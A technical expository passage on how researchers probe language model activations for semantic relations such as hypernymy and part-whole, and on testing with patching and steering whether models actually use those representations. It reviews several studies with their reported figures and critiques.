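An axis gives a position for any word, and a prompt gives a vector for any condition, even if they don't measure what the researcher intended. One check is whether lines drawn from different word pairs for the same aspect agree better with each other than with lines for other aspects, as they should if they define a common direction. Grand and colleagues compared each of their nine lines for an aspect with the average of the other eight. The mean cosine was 0.533, compared with 0.095 for the average line of a different aspect.

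An axis also needs words for both ends. When Grand and colleagues used only words for the high end, such as "large", the median correlation with human ratings fell from 0.47 to 0.18, and with only words for the low end it fell to 0. The vector for "large" also reflects that the word is a common adjective, and subtracting the vector for "small" removes much of this.

When the positions don't match human ratings, the aspect may be unclear. Grand and colleagues dropped four combinations, including clothing by size and cities by temperature, because people barely agreed with one another. Across the remaining combinations, however, agreement among people correlated only weakly (0.22) with how well the positions matched their ratings, so disagreement doesn't explain most of the failures. For cities by cost, either the words chosen for the ends of the axis don't suit cities or the vectors lack the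 information. Trying other words would help to tell which.

Prompts with a vague condition score lower against known labels. When PonTE grouped Amazon reviews by product, "the category" scored 22.8 and "the name of the product category" scored 30.5. The word the model would produce next can also reveal the problem. For two descriptions of men's clothes, one with a shirt and tie and the other with a suit, PonTE's model produced "Formal" both times. The converted cosine was 4.52, but people had rated the similarity of the clothes only 2 out of 5. The vectors apparently reflected how formal the clothes were rather than what the men were wearing.

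### What the researcher has to supply

Both methods measure an aspect that someone has already chosen. A researcher who doesn't know how two words are alike could compare them on all 32 of Kozlowski and Boutyline's axes and look for the smallest difference. But two words can share a position because the axis applies to neither of them. For example, "piano" and "Tuesday" may both lie halfway between "kind" and "cruel" because neither has anything to do with kindness.

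The list of aspects may also omit the one that two concepts share. "Boat" and "water" are linked because boats travel on water, and a line between two opposite adjectives can't express that. A researcher could name the link in a prompt, but only after thinking of it.

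## Identifying how a given pair is related

A high cosine between the activations for "dog" and "animal" is little help in identifying how the two are related. The cosine is the same in either direction, so it can't show that a dog is a kind of animal rather than the reverse. To identify the relation without having to suggest an answer first, a researcher could train a probe on pairs with known relations and apply it to this pair, or list what the two activations have in common.

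### Scores that change when the words swap places

A bilinear score can depend on the order. It multiplies every coordinate of one vector by every coordinate of the other, weights each product by an entry of a matrix W, and adds up the results:

score(w, v) = wᵀWv

If W is the identity matrix, the score is the ordinary dot product. With other matrices, swapping the two words can change the score. Suppose "dog" is w = (1, 0), "animal" is v = (0.6, 0.8), and W has zeros everywhere except for a 1 in the first row and second column. The score is then the first coordinate of the first word times the second coordinate of the second word. For "dog" and "animal" it is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and for "animal" and "dog" it is 0.6 × 0 = 0. Both vectors have length 1, so their cosine is 0.6 in either order.

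If W is symmetric, so that swapping its rows and columns leaves it the same, the order of the words makes no difference. The weighted dot products in earlier sections, such as the causal inner product and the one built from concept heads, use symmetric matrices, so they can't detect the direction of a relation.

### Six relations in three kinds of language model

Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, trained a probe with one matrix for each of six relations between nouns and one for unrelated nouns. A hypernym is a more general word ("animal" for "dog"), and a hyponym is a more specific one ("dog" for "animal"). A holonym names the whole ("body" for "leg"), and a meronym names the part. The other two relations are synonymy and antonymy. The probe turns the seven scores into probabilities and picks the most probable relation:

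P(r | w, v) = exp(wᵀW_r v) / Σₛ exp(wᵀW_s v)

For a fixed word w, each matrix W_r defines a direction W_rᵀw, and the score measures how far v lies along that direction. The probe therefore tests, for example, whether the hypernyms of "dog" lie in a different region of the space from its parts.

The nouns came from SemCor, the collection with labelled word senses, and the two words of a pair always came from different sentences. The main test used 2.70 million combinations of word occurrences, drawn from far fewer pairs of senses, ranging from 3,573 for hyponyms to 137 for antonyms. The models were LLaMA-3.1-8B (2024), which reads from left to right; ModernBERT-large (2024), which fills in masked words; and LLaDA-8B (2025), a diffusion model that fills in many masked words over several steps. FastText provided fixed word vectors for comparison.

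The table shows F1 scores from the final layer. F1 combines the share of a relation's pairs that the probe finds with how often the probe is right when it predicts that relation. Cao and colleagues subtracted the F1 of a probe trained on random vectors, so a score of zero means the probe did no better with activations than with random vectors.

| Relation | FastText | ModernBERT | LLaDA | LLaMA |
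|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernym | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Hyponym | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Holonym | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Meronym | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Synonym | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Antonym | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

In all three language models, the four asymmetric relations were more distinct than synonymy and antonymy. The amount of data doesn't explain why synonymy was less distinct. Synonyms had about as many combinations as holonyms (195,000 and 187,000) and more pairs of senses (1,637 and 353), yet LLaMA's score was 0.10 for synonyms and 0.27 for holonyms. The antonym scores are less certain because they come from few pairs.

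All the scores for real relations are low. Even before the subtraction, LLaMA's F1 for hypernyms was 0.49. Cao and colleagues suggest that models may not learn semantic relations reliably from the distribution of words alone. The size of the probe may also lower the scores. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, so each matrix has 16.8 million entries, and many different matrices could fit the training pairs without working on new words.

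They also swapped the words in each pair. The probe passed if it named the right relation in both orders, for instance hypernym for "robin" and "bird" and hyponym for "bird" and "robin". After the subtraction, LLaMA's pass rate was 0.18 for hypernyms, 0.17 for hyponyms and at most 0.07 for the other relations. The probe's design makes this test harder than necessary, so the low rates don't necessarily mean that LLaMA represents direction poorly. The probe had to learn seven separate matrices from data that never contained the same pair of senses in both orders. If the hyponym matrix were the hypernym matrix with rows and columns swapped, swapping the words would also swap the hypernym and hyponym scores. With the same constraint on holonyms and meronyms, and symmetric matrices for the other relations, every correct answer would stay correct after a swap.

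Another 6.88 million combinations tested indirect relations. A robin is a bird and a bird is an animal, so "animal" is also a hypernym of "robin", two steps away. After training on direct pairs only, the LLaMA probe scored above 0.10 at distances of two to six steps, but below zero at nine. The drop may be because distant hypernyms such as "object" occur in very different contexts from the specific word.

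### Both words in one sentence

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, gave the model both words in sentences such as "A and B are connected". They took 1,000 pairs from WordNet for each of four relations and 1,000 unrelated pairs, and averaged the activations of all tokens in the sentence. A linear probe then classified each pair into one of the five classes, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.20. No word appeared in both the training and test pairs. The table shows the accuracy at the best layer for each class.

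| Class | Pythia-70M (2023) | GPT-2 (2019) | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hyponyms | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Hypernyms | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Antonyms were the easiest relation to identify in Diera and Scherp's study and among the hardest in Cao and colleagues', although both used Llama 3.1 8B. One likely reason is that a model reading both words together can work out their relation and represent it, which it can't do when the words come from separate texts. Deng found the same contrast between sentences read together and sentences read separately. The word pairs also differed, since Diera and Scherp included verbs and adjectives. Some antonyms, such as "likely" and "unlikely", can also be identified by word form, because one has a negative prefix.

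Cosine similarity hardly separated the groups. In Pythia, the cosines for synonyms and antonyms differed modestly in the input vectors but not in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the average cosines also became nearly the same for all groups. If these are raw cosines, anisotropy could explain much of this.

To test whether the activations encode direction, Diera and Scherp reversed the words in each sentence and swapped the hypernym and hyponym labels. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for pairs originally labelled as hypernyms and from 0.89 to 0.65 for those originally labelled as hyponyms. The accuracy of 0.65 is good evidence that the activations encode direction, because a probe that ignored order would give the same answer both times and so could score at most 0.11 on the reversed hyponym pairs. Diera and Scherp also conclude that the models encode direction unevenly, favouring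 hypernymy. This is less clear, because the right answer for the reversed hyponym pairs is "hypernym", so the drop to 0.65 seems to be a failure to recognise hypernyms.

A probe's predictions also depend on the sentence around the pair. With the new phrase "A occurs with B", the probe's average accuracy across Llama's layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47, although its accuracy at the best layer did not drop much.

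Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, used probes to classify relations between named people and things while a model was writing. The probes took as input what each attention head contributed just before the model produced the second name. With five relations to choose from and five examples of each, they were 91 per cent accurate in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. But the text stated the relation, for instance by calling a woman the wife of one man and mother of another. The result therefore shows that a probe can find a relation the model has just read about, which is easier than finding an unstated one.

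Good average accuracy can still leave the answer for a single pair in doubt. Suppose a probe is right for 93 per cent of unrelated pairs and 83 per cent of related ones, roughly Llama's figures in the table. If one pair in 100 is related, then out of 10,000 pairs the probe will identify about 83 relations correctly and report about 693 that don't exist, so about one reported relation in nine will be right. That share rises if the researcher starts with pairs that have a high cosine, since more of these are likely to be related.

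### Part–whole directions that differ by class

A simpler approach is to look for one direction that leads from any whole to its parts. Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, tested this in Llama 2 7B (2023) by subtracting the vector for each whole from the vector for its part, as in "wheel" minus "car". They then took the dot product of each pair's difference with the average difference of the other pairs. It was positive for 69 to 73 per cent of pairs, depending on the set of vectors, and around zero for random pairs.

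They then computed separate directions for four classes. The table shows the average dot products, with the direction's class at the top.

| Pairs | Vehicles | Mammals | Buildings | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Each direction fits its own class and little else, apart from a slight overlap between mammals and birds. Proietti and Lenci conclude that the model lacks a general representation of the part–whole relation. Their evidence comes from the input vectors and output-word vectors, so the layers in between could still contain one.

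The strong fit within classes may also come from repeated words. The 51 vehicle pairs contain only seven vehicles, so each vehicle appears in about seven pairs. If several pairs subtract the "car" vector, their average contains the negative of that vector, and any other pair that subtracts "car" will match it. Building the direction from some vehicles and testing it on others would show how much of the fit remains without the repeated words.

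### Learning the words instead of the relation

The same problem affects probes trained to recognise hypernyms. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) gives the example of a training set that pairs "dog", "cat" and "cow" each with "animal". A classifier can learn from these pairs that "animal" is a typical hypernym, and then accept any pair that ends in "animal". *HyperLex* (2016) describes models that gave a high score even to "plant" and "animal".

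Some probes have no way to do better. Like the side-by-side probe that Deng cites for sentences, a linear probe on two word vectors only adds up a separate score for each word:

score(w, v) = a · w + b · v

It follows that

score(dog, animal) + score(oak, tree) = score(dog, tree) + score(oak, animal)

The two true pairs can't both score above a threshold while the two false pairs score below it. Subtracting the vectors first doesn't help, because subtraction is the special case a = −b. *Relations such as Hypernymy* (2016) recounts an analysis by Omer Levy and colleagues (2015), who found that both kinds of probe learned how typical the category word was, not how the two words were related.

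A bilinear score can separate the four pairs, but it can still use the shortcut. If activations share a large common vector μ, so that w = μ + w′, then

wᵀWv = μᵀWv + w′ᵀWv

The term μᵀWv depends only on v, so W can give every typical hypernym a high score through this term. Centring the activations removes most of it.

Seeing one of the test words in training can raise a classifier's accuracy a lot. Cao and colleagues describe an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues (2020), who trained a small neural network on BERT's activations to tell hypernym pairs from other pairs. Accuracy was below 0.60 when both test words were new, not much better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. It was above 0.90 when only the hypernym was new. The network could probably guess the answer from the familiar word alone, because that word had appeared mostly with one label in training.

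The usual remedy is a lexical split, in which the training and test pairs have no words in common. *Improving Hypernymy Detection* recommends separate words for the validation set too, since a researcher who tunes the probe on words it has already seen will favour settings that help it memorise. Cao and colleagues also kept forms of the same word, such as "body" and "bodies", on the same side of the split. The researcher has to discard any pair with one word on each side, which is three eighths of all pairs if a quarter of the words go into the test set and pairs combine words at random.

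Even with a lexical split, words in the test set can have vectors similar to those in the training set. *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) points out that "device" in the training set and "appliance" in the test set are near each other and both typical hypernyms. A probe could learn the region where such words lie and accept any pair whose second word is there. A better test makes false pairs by shuffling the true ones, as Fournier and colleagues did with countries and capitals. For example, "dog" and "animal" and "oak" and "tree" would become "dog" and "tree", and "oak" and "animal". Each word then appears equally often in true and false pairs, so neither word alone shows whether a pair is true. Cao and colleagues drew their unrelated pairs at random, as did Diera and Scherp, so a lexical split alone doesn't rule out this shortcut in their results.

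### Listing the features two items share

A probe can only choose from the relations in its training data. A sparse autoencoder offers a more open answer, because it writes each activation as a sum of feature directions:

x ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant vector, each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and each fᵢ is the strength of that feature. For any given word, most features are inactive, meaning their strength is zero. To compare two words, a researcher lists the features that are active for both and reads their labels.

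The table gives invented strengths for the words from earlier examples.

| Feature | boat | ship | water | coat | Active for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular noun | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 word in 2 |
| Vessel | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 word in 500 |
| The sea | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 word in 100 |
| Ends in "-oat" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 word in 2,000 |
| Clothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 word in 200 |

"Boat" and "ship" share three features: singular noun, vessel and the sea. "Boat" shares the sea feature with "water", the ending feature with "coat", and singular noun with both. If the feature directions have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying the two words' strengths on each shared feature and adding the results gives their dot product (leaving out the constant). For "boat" and "ship" it is 9 + 30 + 6 = 45, and the vessel feature contributes two thirds of that. The list of shared features therefore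 explains the score and shows what the words have in common.

The dot product for "boat" and "coat" is 9 + 2 = 11. The "singular noun" feature contributes 82 per cent of this score, but it does little to explain how these two words are related, because half of all words have it. Sorting the shared features by rarity puts the words' ending first. If the ending feature is active for one word in 2,000, two words chosen at random will share it about once in 4 million pairs, compared with once in four for "singular noun".

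For a general relation such as hypernymy, the list of relevant features can be long. Diera and Scherp ranked autoencoder features by how strongly a probe relied on them, and kept the top 256 for each relation in Llama and the top 296 in the smaller models. In Llama, adding a relation's features to unrelated pairs raised the share of those pairs that the probe assigned to that relation by 66 to 79 percentage points, while adding random features had less than a tenth of the effect. Some effect was to be expected, because they had chosen the features by their weight in the same probe. They didn't test whether the model's own output changed.

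### Neurons shared by a category and its members

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, compared concepts by their neurons in three Pythia models (2023) with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. For each concept, they used 400 generated sentences that contained it and 1,000 that didn't. They tested every neuron as a classifier for the two groups, and called it an expert if its average precision was above 0.5. (Guessing would give about 0.29.) The similarity of two concepts is the number of experts they share divided by the number that belong to either:

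J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If "dog" has 300 experts, "cat" has 400 and they share 200, the similarity is 200/500 = 0.4. Across 1,000 word pairs from MEN, a collection of human ratings, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the ratings in the largest model. The correlation was at most 0.25 for cosines between the final-layer activations of single words.

The comparison favours the neurons, because the neuron results use hundreds of sentences per concept while each cosine compares two words out of context. A fairer cosine would use activations averaged over the same 400 sentences and then centred. Sentences about dogs also mention leashes and walks, so the overlap may reflect relatedness as much as similarity.

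Fedzechkina and colleagues looked for categories by taking the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" and counting how many were also experts for "animal". In the 12-billion-parameter model, 42 per cent were. Across categories, the share ranged from 32 per cent for occupations to 76 per cent for sports. It was between 1 and 15 per cent when they paired category words with the wrong members. The category word gives these neurons a rough label, since they respond to it as well as to several animals. However, sentences about dogs and cats often contain the word "animal", so some of these neurons may just be responding to that word.

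The overlap measure can't identify the direction of a relation, because J(A, B) equals J(B, A). It also doesn't single out category words, since two members of a category, such as "dog" and "cat", generally overlapped more than a category word and one of its members.

Two concepts can also activate the same neuron without having any feature in common. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a rotation can make neurons respond to several features even though the features stay at right angles. For example, the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) are at right angles, but both activate the first neuron.

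### What nearness between features means

Feature directions in real models are not all at right angles, so features that two words don't share can also raise the dot product of their activations. Suppose a larger autoencoder has no general vessel feature. "Boat" activates "small boats" with strength 5, and "ship" activates "cargo ships" with strength 6. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, they add 5 × 6 × 0.6 = 18 to the dot product, although the words share neither feature. A researcher who looked only at shared features would miss that both words name vessels.

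Whether that nearness means anything is disputed. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that this works because features are rarely active together, so the model can represent more of them with only occasional interference. On this view, two features may overlap only because there are too few dimensions to keep them apart. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a set of artificial test data for autoencoders, notes that cosines between random directions shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of dimensions, though some pairs overlap more by chance. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical cosine is about 0.016. Even among 32,768 random directions, a direction's nearest neighbour would have a cosine of only about 0.07,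 so a cosine of 0.6 needs an explanation other than chance.

A post by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the positions of features contain structure that superposition doesn't explain. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that the days of the week lie on a circle in order, as do the months. Related features form groups on two-dimensional maps. When researchers train a larger autoencoder, one feature often splits into several with related meanings. We wouldn't expect these patterns if the positions depended only on fitting all the feature directions into the available space.

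One reply is that features lie near each other because they tend to occur together, so a table of correlations could describe their arrangement. A later reviewer of the post objects that the full table contains nearly the same information as the positions, so it leaves the interesting part unexplained.

Even if nearness between features is meaningful, it can reflect different aspects in different places. On an evenly spaced circle of the seven days, nearness follows their order in the week, with a cosine of 0.62 between neighbouring days, −0.22 between days two steps apart and −0.90 between days three steps apart. In another example, from the post, a sentence about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and also near sentences about boats. A researcher who uses a feature's neighbours to label it therefore still has to ask which aspect they share, as she did with words.

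The autoencoder can also add overlap between features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested autoencoders on artificial data with 50 known features in 40 dimensions, varying how many features the autoencoder could use at once. The average cosine between the learned directions was lowest when this number was about right for the data. Two features may therefore look alike because the autoencoder has mixed them, even if the model doesn't represent them as similar.

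### Wrong labels and missing relations

A list of shared features can reveal an aspect that the researcher had not thought of, such as a common ending or a link to the sea. But people or language models usually write the labels after looking at the texts where a feature is most active, so a label may not fit other texts that activate it. The Apollo Research post notes that even the clearest features are hard to describe in a way that covers most cases where the feature is active and few where it isn't. A researcher can check the label "vessel" by using it to predict which new words will activate the feature, including words such as "bowl" that fit another sense of the word. The study of nine models found that features blending a word's senses are common, and these may fail this check.

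A researcher can find features shared by nearly all words by also listing the features shared by control pairs. If "boat" shares a feature with most nouns of similar frequency and length, that feature is little evidence of how "boat" and "ship" are related. Repeating the comparison with a second autoencoder of a different size also helps, since a general feature in one may be several narrow features in the other.

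Some relations are not shared properties. "Wheel" and "car" may both activate a feature for vehicles, but this doesn't show that a wheel is part of a car. The same feature would also be shared by "car" and "lorry", two things of the same kind, and by "car" and "vehicle", where one word names the category of the other. To tell these relations apart, the researcher needs a score that depends on the order of the two words, or an activation from a text in which the model has read both words.

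## Checking that the model uses the shared aspect

An activation can contain an aspect that the rest of the model never uses. Suppose the activations for "boat" and "ship" share a feature labeled "vessel", and the label also fits new words. The label is then correct, but the later layers may not use the feature. To find out, a researcher has to change that part of the activation and see whether the output changes.

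### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe how activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. In one example, a model computes a result from two numbers, x and y. All the points (x, y) in its data lie on a complicated curve, but the model treats x and y as independent. A researcher who studied the activations would find the curve and might think it important.

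Suppose that y always equals x² in the data and the model computes x + 2y. It would do the same calculation for (3, 5), which isn't on the curve y = x², so the curve comes from the data and plays no part in the computation. Similarly, texts that mention boats often mention water, and this could leave a trace in the activations of both words even if later layers don't use it.

A description of the activations can also miss an aspect that the model uses. Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. Sparse autoencoders are trained to describe activations with few active features. One trained on these activations would learn a feature for each of the four objects, so that each object activates one feature instead of two. A blue square and a red square would then share no features, even though the later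 layers use the fact that both are squares.

One commenter on the post replies that a layer's activations contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, so they are still a good place to start. Others suggest using gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each coordinate changes slightly. For a small network that computes x² with ten neurons, the gradient points along the one direction that matters for the output, which the activations alone don't reveal. Jake Mendel replies that researchers can test a feature by changing it while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected. A coauthor agrees that the post's argument is not decisive.

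Mendel's reply is the most useful one here. A researcher who already suspects that "boat" and "ship" are alike in kind only needs to test whether one part of the activation space matters, and she can do that without a correct description of the whole space.

### Three ways to change an activation

Let h be the activation to change, and let U contain the directions thought to carry the shared aspect, as in the earlier formula for projection. Then UUᵀh is the part of h along those directions.

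| Method | New activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − UUᵀ(h − m) | Replaces the part with its average, where m is the average activation |
| Patching | h + UUᵀ(s − h) | Replaces the part with the same part of s, an activation from another text |
| Steering | h + βv | Adds β times a chosen direction v |

An earlier example used four coordinates, the first two for kind and the last two for spelling. "Boat" was at (3, 1, 4, 0), "ship" at (3, 2, 0, 4) and "coat" at (−1, 3, 4, 0). Patching the kind of "boat" into "ship" gives (3, 1, 0, 4), which is almost the same as the original "ship". Patching in the kind of "coat" gives (−1, 3, 0, 4), which has the spelling of "ship" and the kind of "coat".

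Before running the test, the researcher should write down which outputs will change and which won't. Otherwise she can nearly always find some output that changed. If the model uses kind to answer whether something floats, the probabilities of "yes" might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Change to "ship" | Does a ship float? | Does "ship" rhyme with "chip"? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.90 |
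| Kind from "boat" | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Kind from "coat" | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| Spelling from "coat" | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Random part from "coat" | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The row for "boat" tests whether the two words share what the model needs to answer the question. This row isn't enough on its own, because the answer would also stay the same if the model didn't use kind at all. The row for "coat" rules out that possibility. The spelling row shows that changing spelling doesn't have the same effect as changing kind, and the random row shows that not every disturbance changes the answer.

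The random change has to be as large as the real one. Two activations usually differ little along a few random directions, so patching those directions would barely change the activation. The researcher can scale the random change up to the same length and repeat it with many random parts. (The earlier test of sense-selective neurons in GPT-2 had a similar control, since the researchers also switched off sense-blind neurons.)

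### Passing an invented property to members of a category

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested which relation between two concepts a model uses to draw an inference. They told models that one category was "daxable", an invented property, and asked whether another was too. Someone who learns that birds are daxable can conclude that robins are, because robins are birds. But people also rely on similarity. In a 1998 study by Steven Sloman, participants extended new properties of birds more readily to robins than to penguins, although they agreed that both were birds.

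The pairs came from THINGS, a collection of everyday objects sorted into categories. Rodriguez and colleagues used 44 categories and 2,016 pairs of a category and a member, such as "bird" and "eagle". They added an equal number of non-members, half of them very similar to the category and half very dissimilar. Among all the items paired with a category, both members and non-members, they counted those above the median similarity as similar and those below it as dissimilar.

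They built two such sets, each with its own measure of similarity. One used word-sense vectors from a language model. The other, SPoSE, used vectors fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. The table shows one category from each set, with answers from Gemma 2 9B (2024). The last column gives the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

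| Category | Item | Member | Similarity | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden tool (SPoSE) | Shovel | Yes | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| | Hose | Yes | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| | Spear | No | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| | Ham | No | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Sea animal (word senses) | Whale | Yes | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| | Coral | Yes | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| | Aquarium | No | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| | Rack | No | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Neither similarity to garden tools nor being a garden tool can explain these answers alone. The model extended the property more readily to a hose than to a spear, although the spear is more similar to garden tools. But a shovel scored higher than a hose, though both are garden tools, and a spear scored higher than a ham, though neither is.

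The other models were Gemma 2 2B (2024), Llama 3 8B (2024) and Mistral 7B (2023), all trained to follow instructions. The four models answered correctly for 84 to 90 per cent of pairs in the word-sense set and 79 to 85 per cent in the SPoSE set. When the property in the question differed from the one in the premise, they answered "no" at least 83 per cent of the time, so they weren't simply answering "yes" to related words.

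The probability of "yes" had a rank correlation with similarity of 0.26 to 0.42 in the word-sense set and 0.59 to 0.68 in the SPoSE set. Membership accounts for part of this correlation, because members tend to be more similar to their category than non-members are. In each half of the table above, a model that answered by membership alone would have a correlation of 0.45. "Yes" was also more likely on average for similar items among members and among non-members separately, which is better evidence that similarity has an effect.

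### Patching the judgment about membership

Rodriguez and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of patching that learns which directions to replace, to find the part of the activation behind these answers. For example, the answer should be "no" for birds and orchids and "yes" for birds and robins, so the method looks for directions that change "no" to "yes" when patched from the robin question into the orchid question. The score is the share of test cases in which patching produces the correct answer to the question the patch came from. Patching with no effect would score about 0.5, because both questions have the same correct answer half of the time.

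Patching worked well at the last token of the second noun, around layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in Gemma 2 9B. As a control, the researchers trained the method to make the models answer with the unrelated words "chart" and "view". The method always scored lower on this control, so it can't learn every change equally well. The researchers didn't patch a random part of the activations or a part for another aspect.

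They then tested the learned directions only on hard pairs, which are dissimilar members and similar non-members. The table shows the scores at the best location.

| Model | Word senses: all pairs | Word senses: hard pairs | SPoSE: all pairs | SPoSE: hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
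| Gemma 2 9B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.67 |

In another test, Rodriguez and colleagues trained the method only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, where membership and similarity give the same answer. Scores then fell substantially on the hard pairs in every model. They conclude that category membership (taxonomy) and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models, which would mean that the part used to judge membership also depends on similarity.

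### Where the entanglement comes from

The size of the drop depends heavily on the stimuli. It was 3 to 5 percentage points with word senses and 17 or 18 with SPoSE. The SPoSE vector for a category is the average of its members' vectors, so this measure of similarity partly depends on which items belong to the category. Some labels are also doubtful. Many people wouldn't call a hose a tool or know that coral is an animal, and if a model's classification of an item is uncertain, the model should be less likely to extend the property to it. Asking each model whether a hose is a garden tool, and keeping only the clear cases, would help separate the effect of uncertain membership from an effect of similarity.

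The scoring may explain much of the rest of the drop, because it compares the answer after patching with the correct answer, not with the model's usual answer. If Gemma 2 9B judges a spear to be a garden tool, patching that judgment into another question counts as a failure even if the patch copies it perfectly. About a third of the SPoSE test pairs were hard, and the model judged about 85 per cent of all SPoSE pairs correctly. If three quarters of its mistakes were on hard pairs, its accuracy there would be about 0.67, the same as its patching score. For the other three models, accuracy on hard pairs would match the patching score if about 60 per cent of the mistakes were on those pairs. Comparing the patching scores with each model's own accuracy on the hard pairs would show whether this explains the drop.

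The test with ambiguous training pairs doesn't show whether the model entangles membership and similarity either. When two aspects predict the same answer, the method can learn directions for either or for a mixture, even if the model represents the aspects separately. A direct test would be to look for two sets of directions, one for membership and one for similarity, and check whether changing one set leaves the other intact.

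The models' answers do depend on similarity, so some of the entanglement is probably in the models. The patching results don't show that it is fundamental. Nor do they show that the models use the nearness of their own activations, because both measures of similarity came from outside the models. (Rodriguez and colleagues chose this so that they could give every model the same pairs.)

Another experiment reversed the nouns, asking for example whether birds are daxable if robins are. In Gemma 2 9B, patching at the second noun had worked in the original order but changed only 7 or 8 per cent of the reversed answers. Patching at the last token of the prompt changed 39 to 57 per cent. The activation at the noun therefore seems to carry something close to "is a kind of", a relation that holds from robins to birds but not the reverse. The activation at the last token may carry mostly the answer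 "yes", regardless of the reason for it.

### Changing the category of a place or person

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. They used five domains and four models, two from the Llama 3 family (2024) and two from Qwen3 (2025), and kept only the links that each model knew. For each domain and each level of the hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the activation of the lower concept (the child) to the activation of the higher one (the parent):

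parent ≈ W × child + b

Running the map backwards gives each parent a direction v among the activations of its children. To identify the parent of a new child, they picked the direction with the highest dot product. To test whether the model uses these directions, they took a prompt about Paris, say, subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany:

h′ = h + β|h|(v_Germany − v_France)

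They did this at every layer, at the last token of the child's name. They counted an edit as successful if the new parent became more probable than the old one.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B: parent identified | Llama 3.1 8B: edit succeeded | Qwen3 14B: parent identified | Qwen3 14B: edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
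| People | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

One edit changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer for Hank Aaron's sport from baseball to soccer, but an edit meant to change LeBron James's sport from basketball to tennis failed. In Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the parents of 76 per cent of organisms, but edits using them changed only 12 per cent of the answers. Good probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction the probe finds.

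The scores were best when the maps, run backwards, kept about 150 to 250 directions (out of 3,072 to 5,120, depending on the model). This is similar to the 256 that Feucht and colleagues kept for analogies. The useful directions also differed between domains. When Sakata and colleagues estimated a map in one domain and used it in another, it often still identified the right parents, but far fewer edits succeeded, and almost none did for some pairs of domains. This fits the earlier finding that part–whole directions for vehicles didn't work for mammals.

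Sakata and colleagues also report that the hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains, and that this shape differs from that of nouns in ordinary texts. The comparison with ordinary nouns isn't entirely fair, because they took the hierarchies from vectors processed by the maps and the ordinary nouns from unprocessed activations.

Directions from two simpler methods usually changed fewer answers, which suggests that the choice of direction matters. But the study doesn't report edits with random directions of the same length. That comparison matters because an edit that only erased the old parent could also pass the test. If both parents then became about equally improbable, the new one would rank higher roughly half the time.

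### What successful and failed changes show

Even if changing this part of the activation changes the output as expected, the model may not normally use this part to produce its output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that patching a subspace can have the intended effect by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

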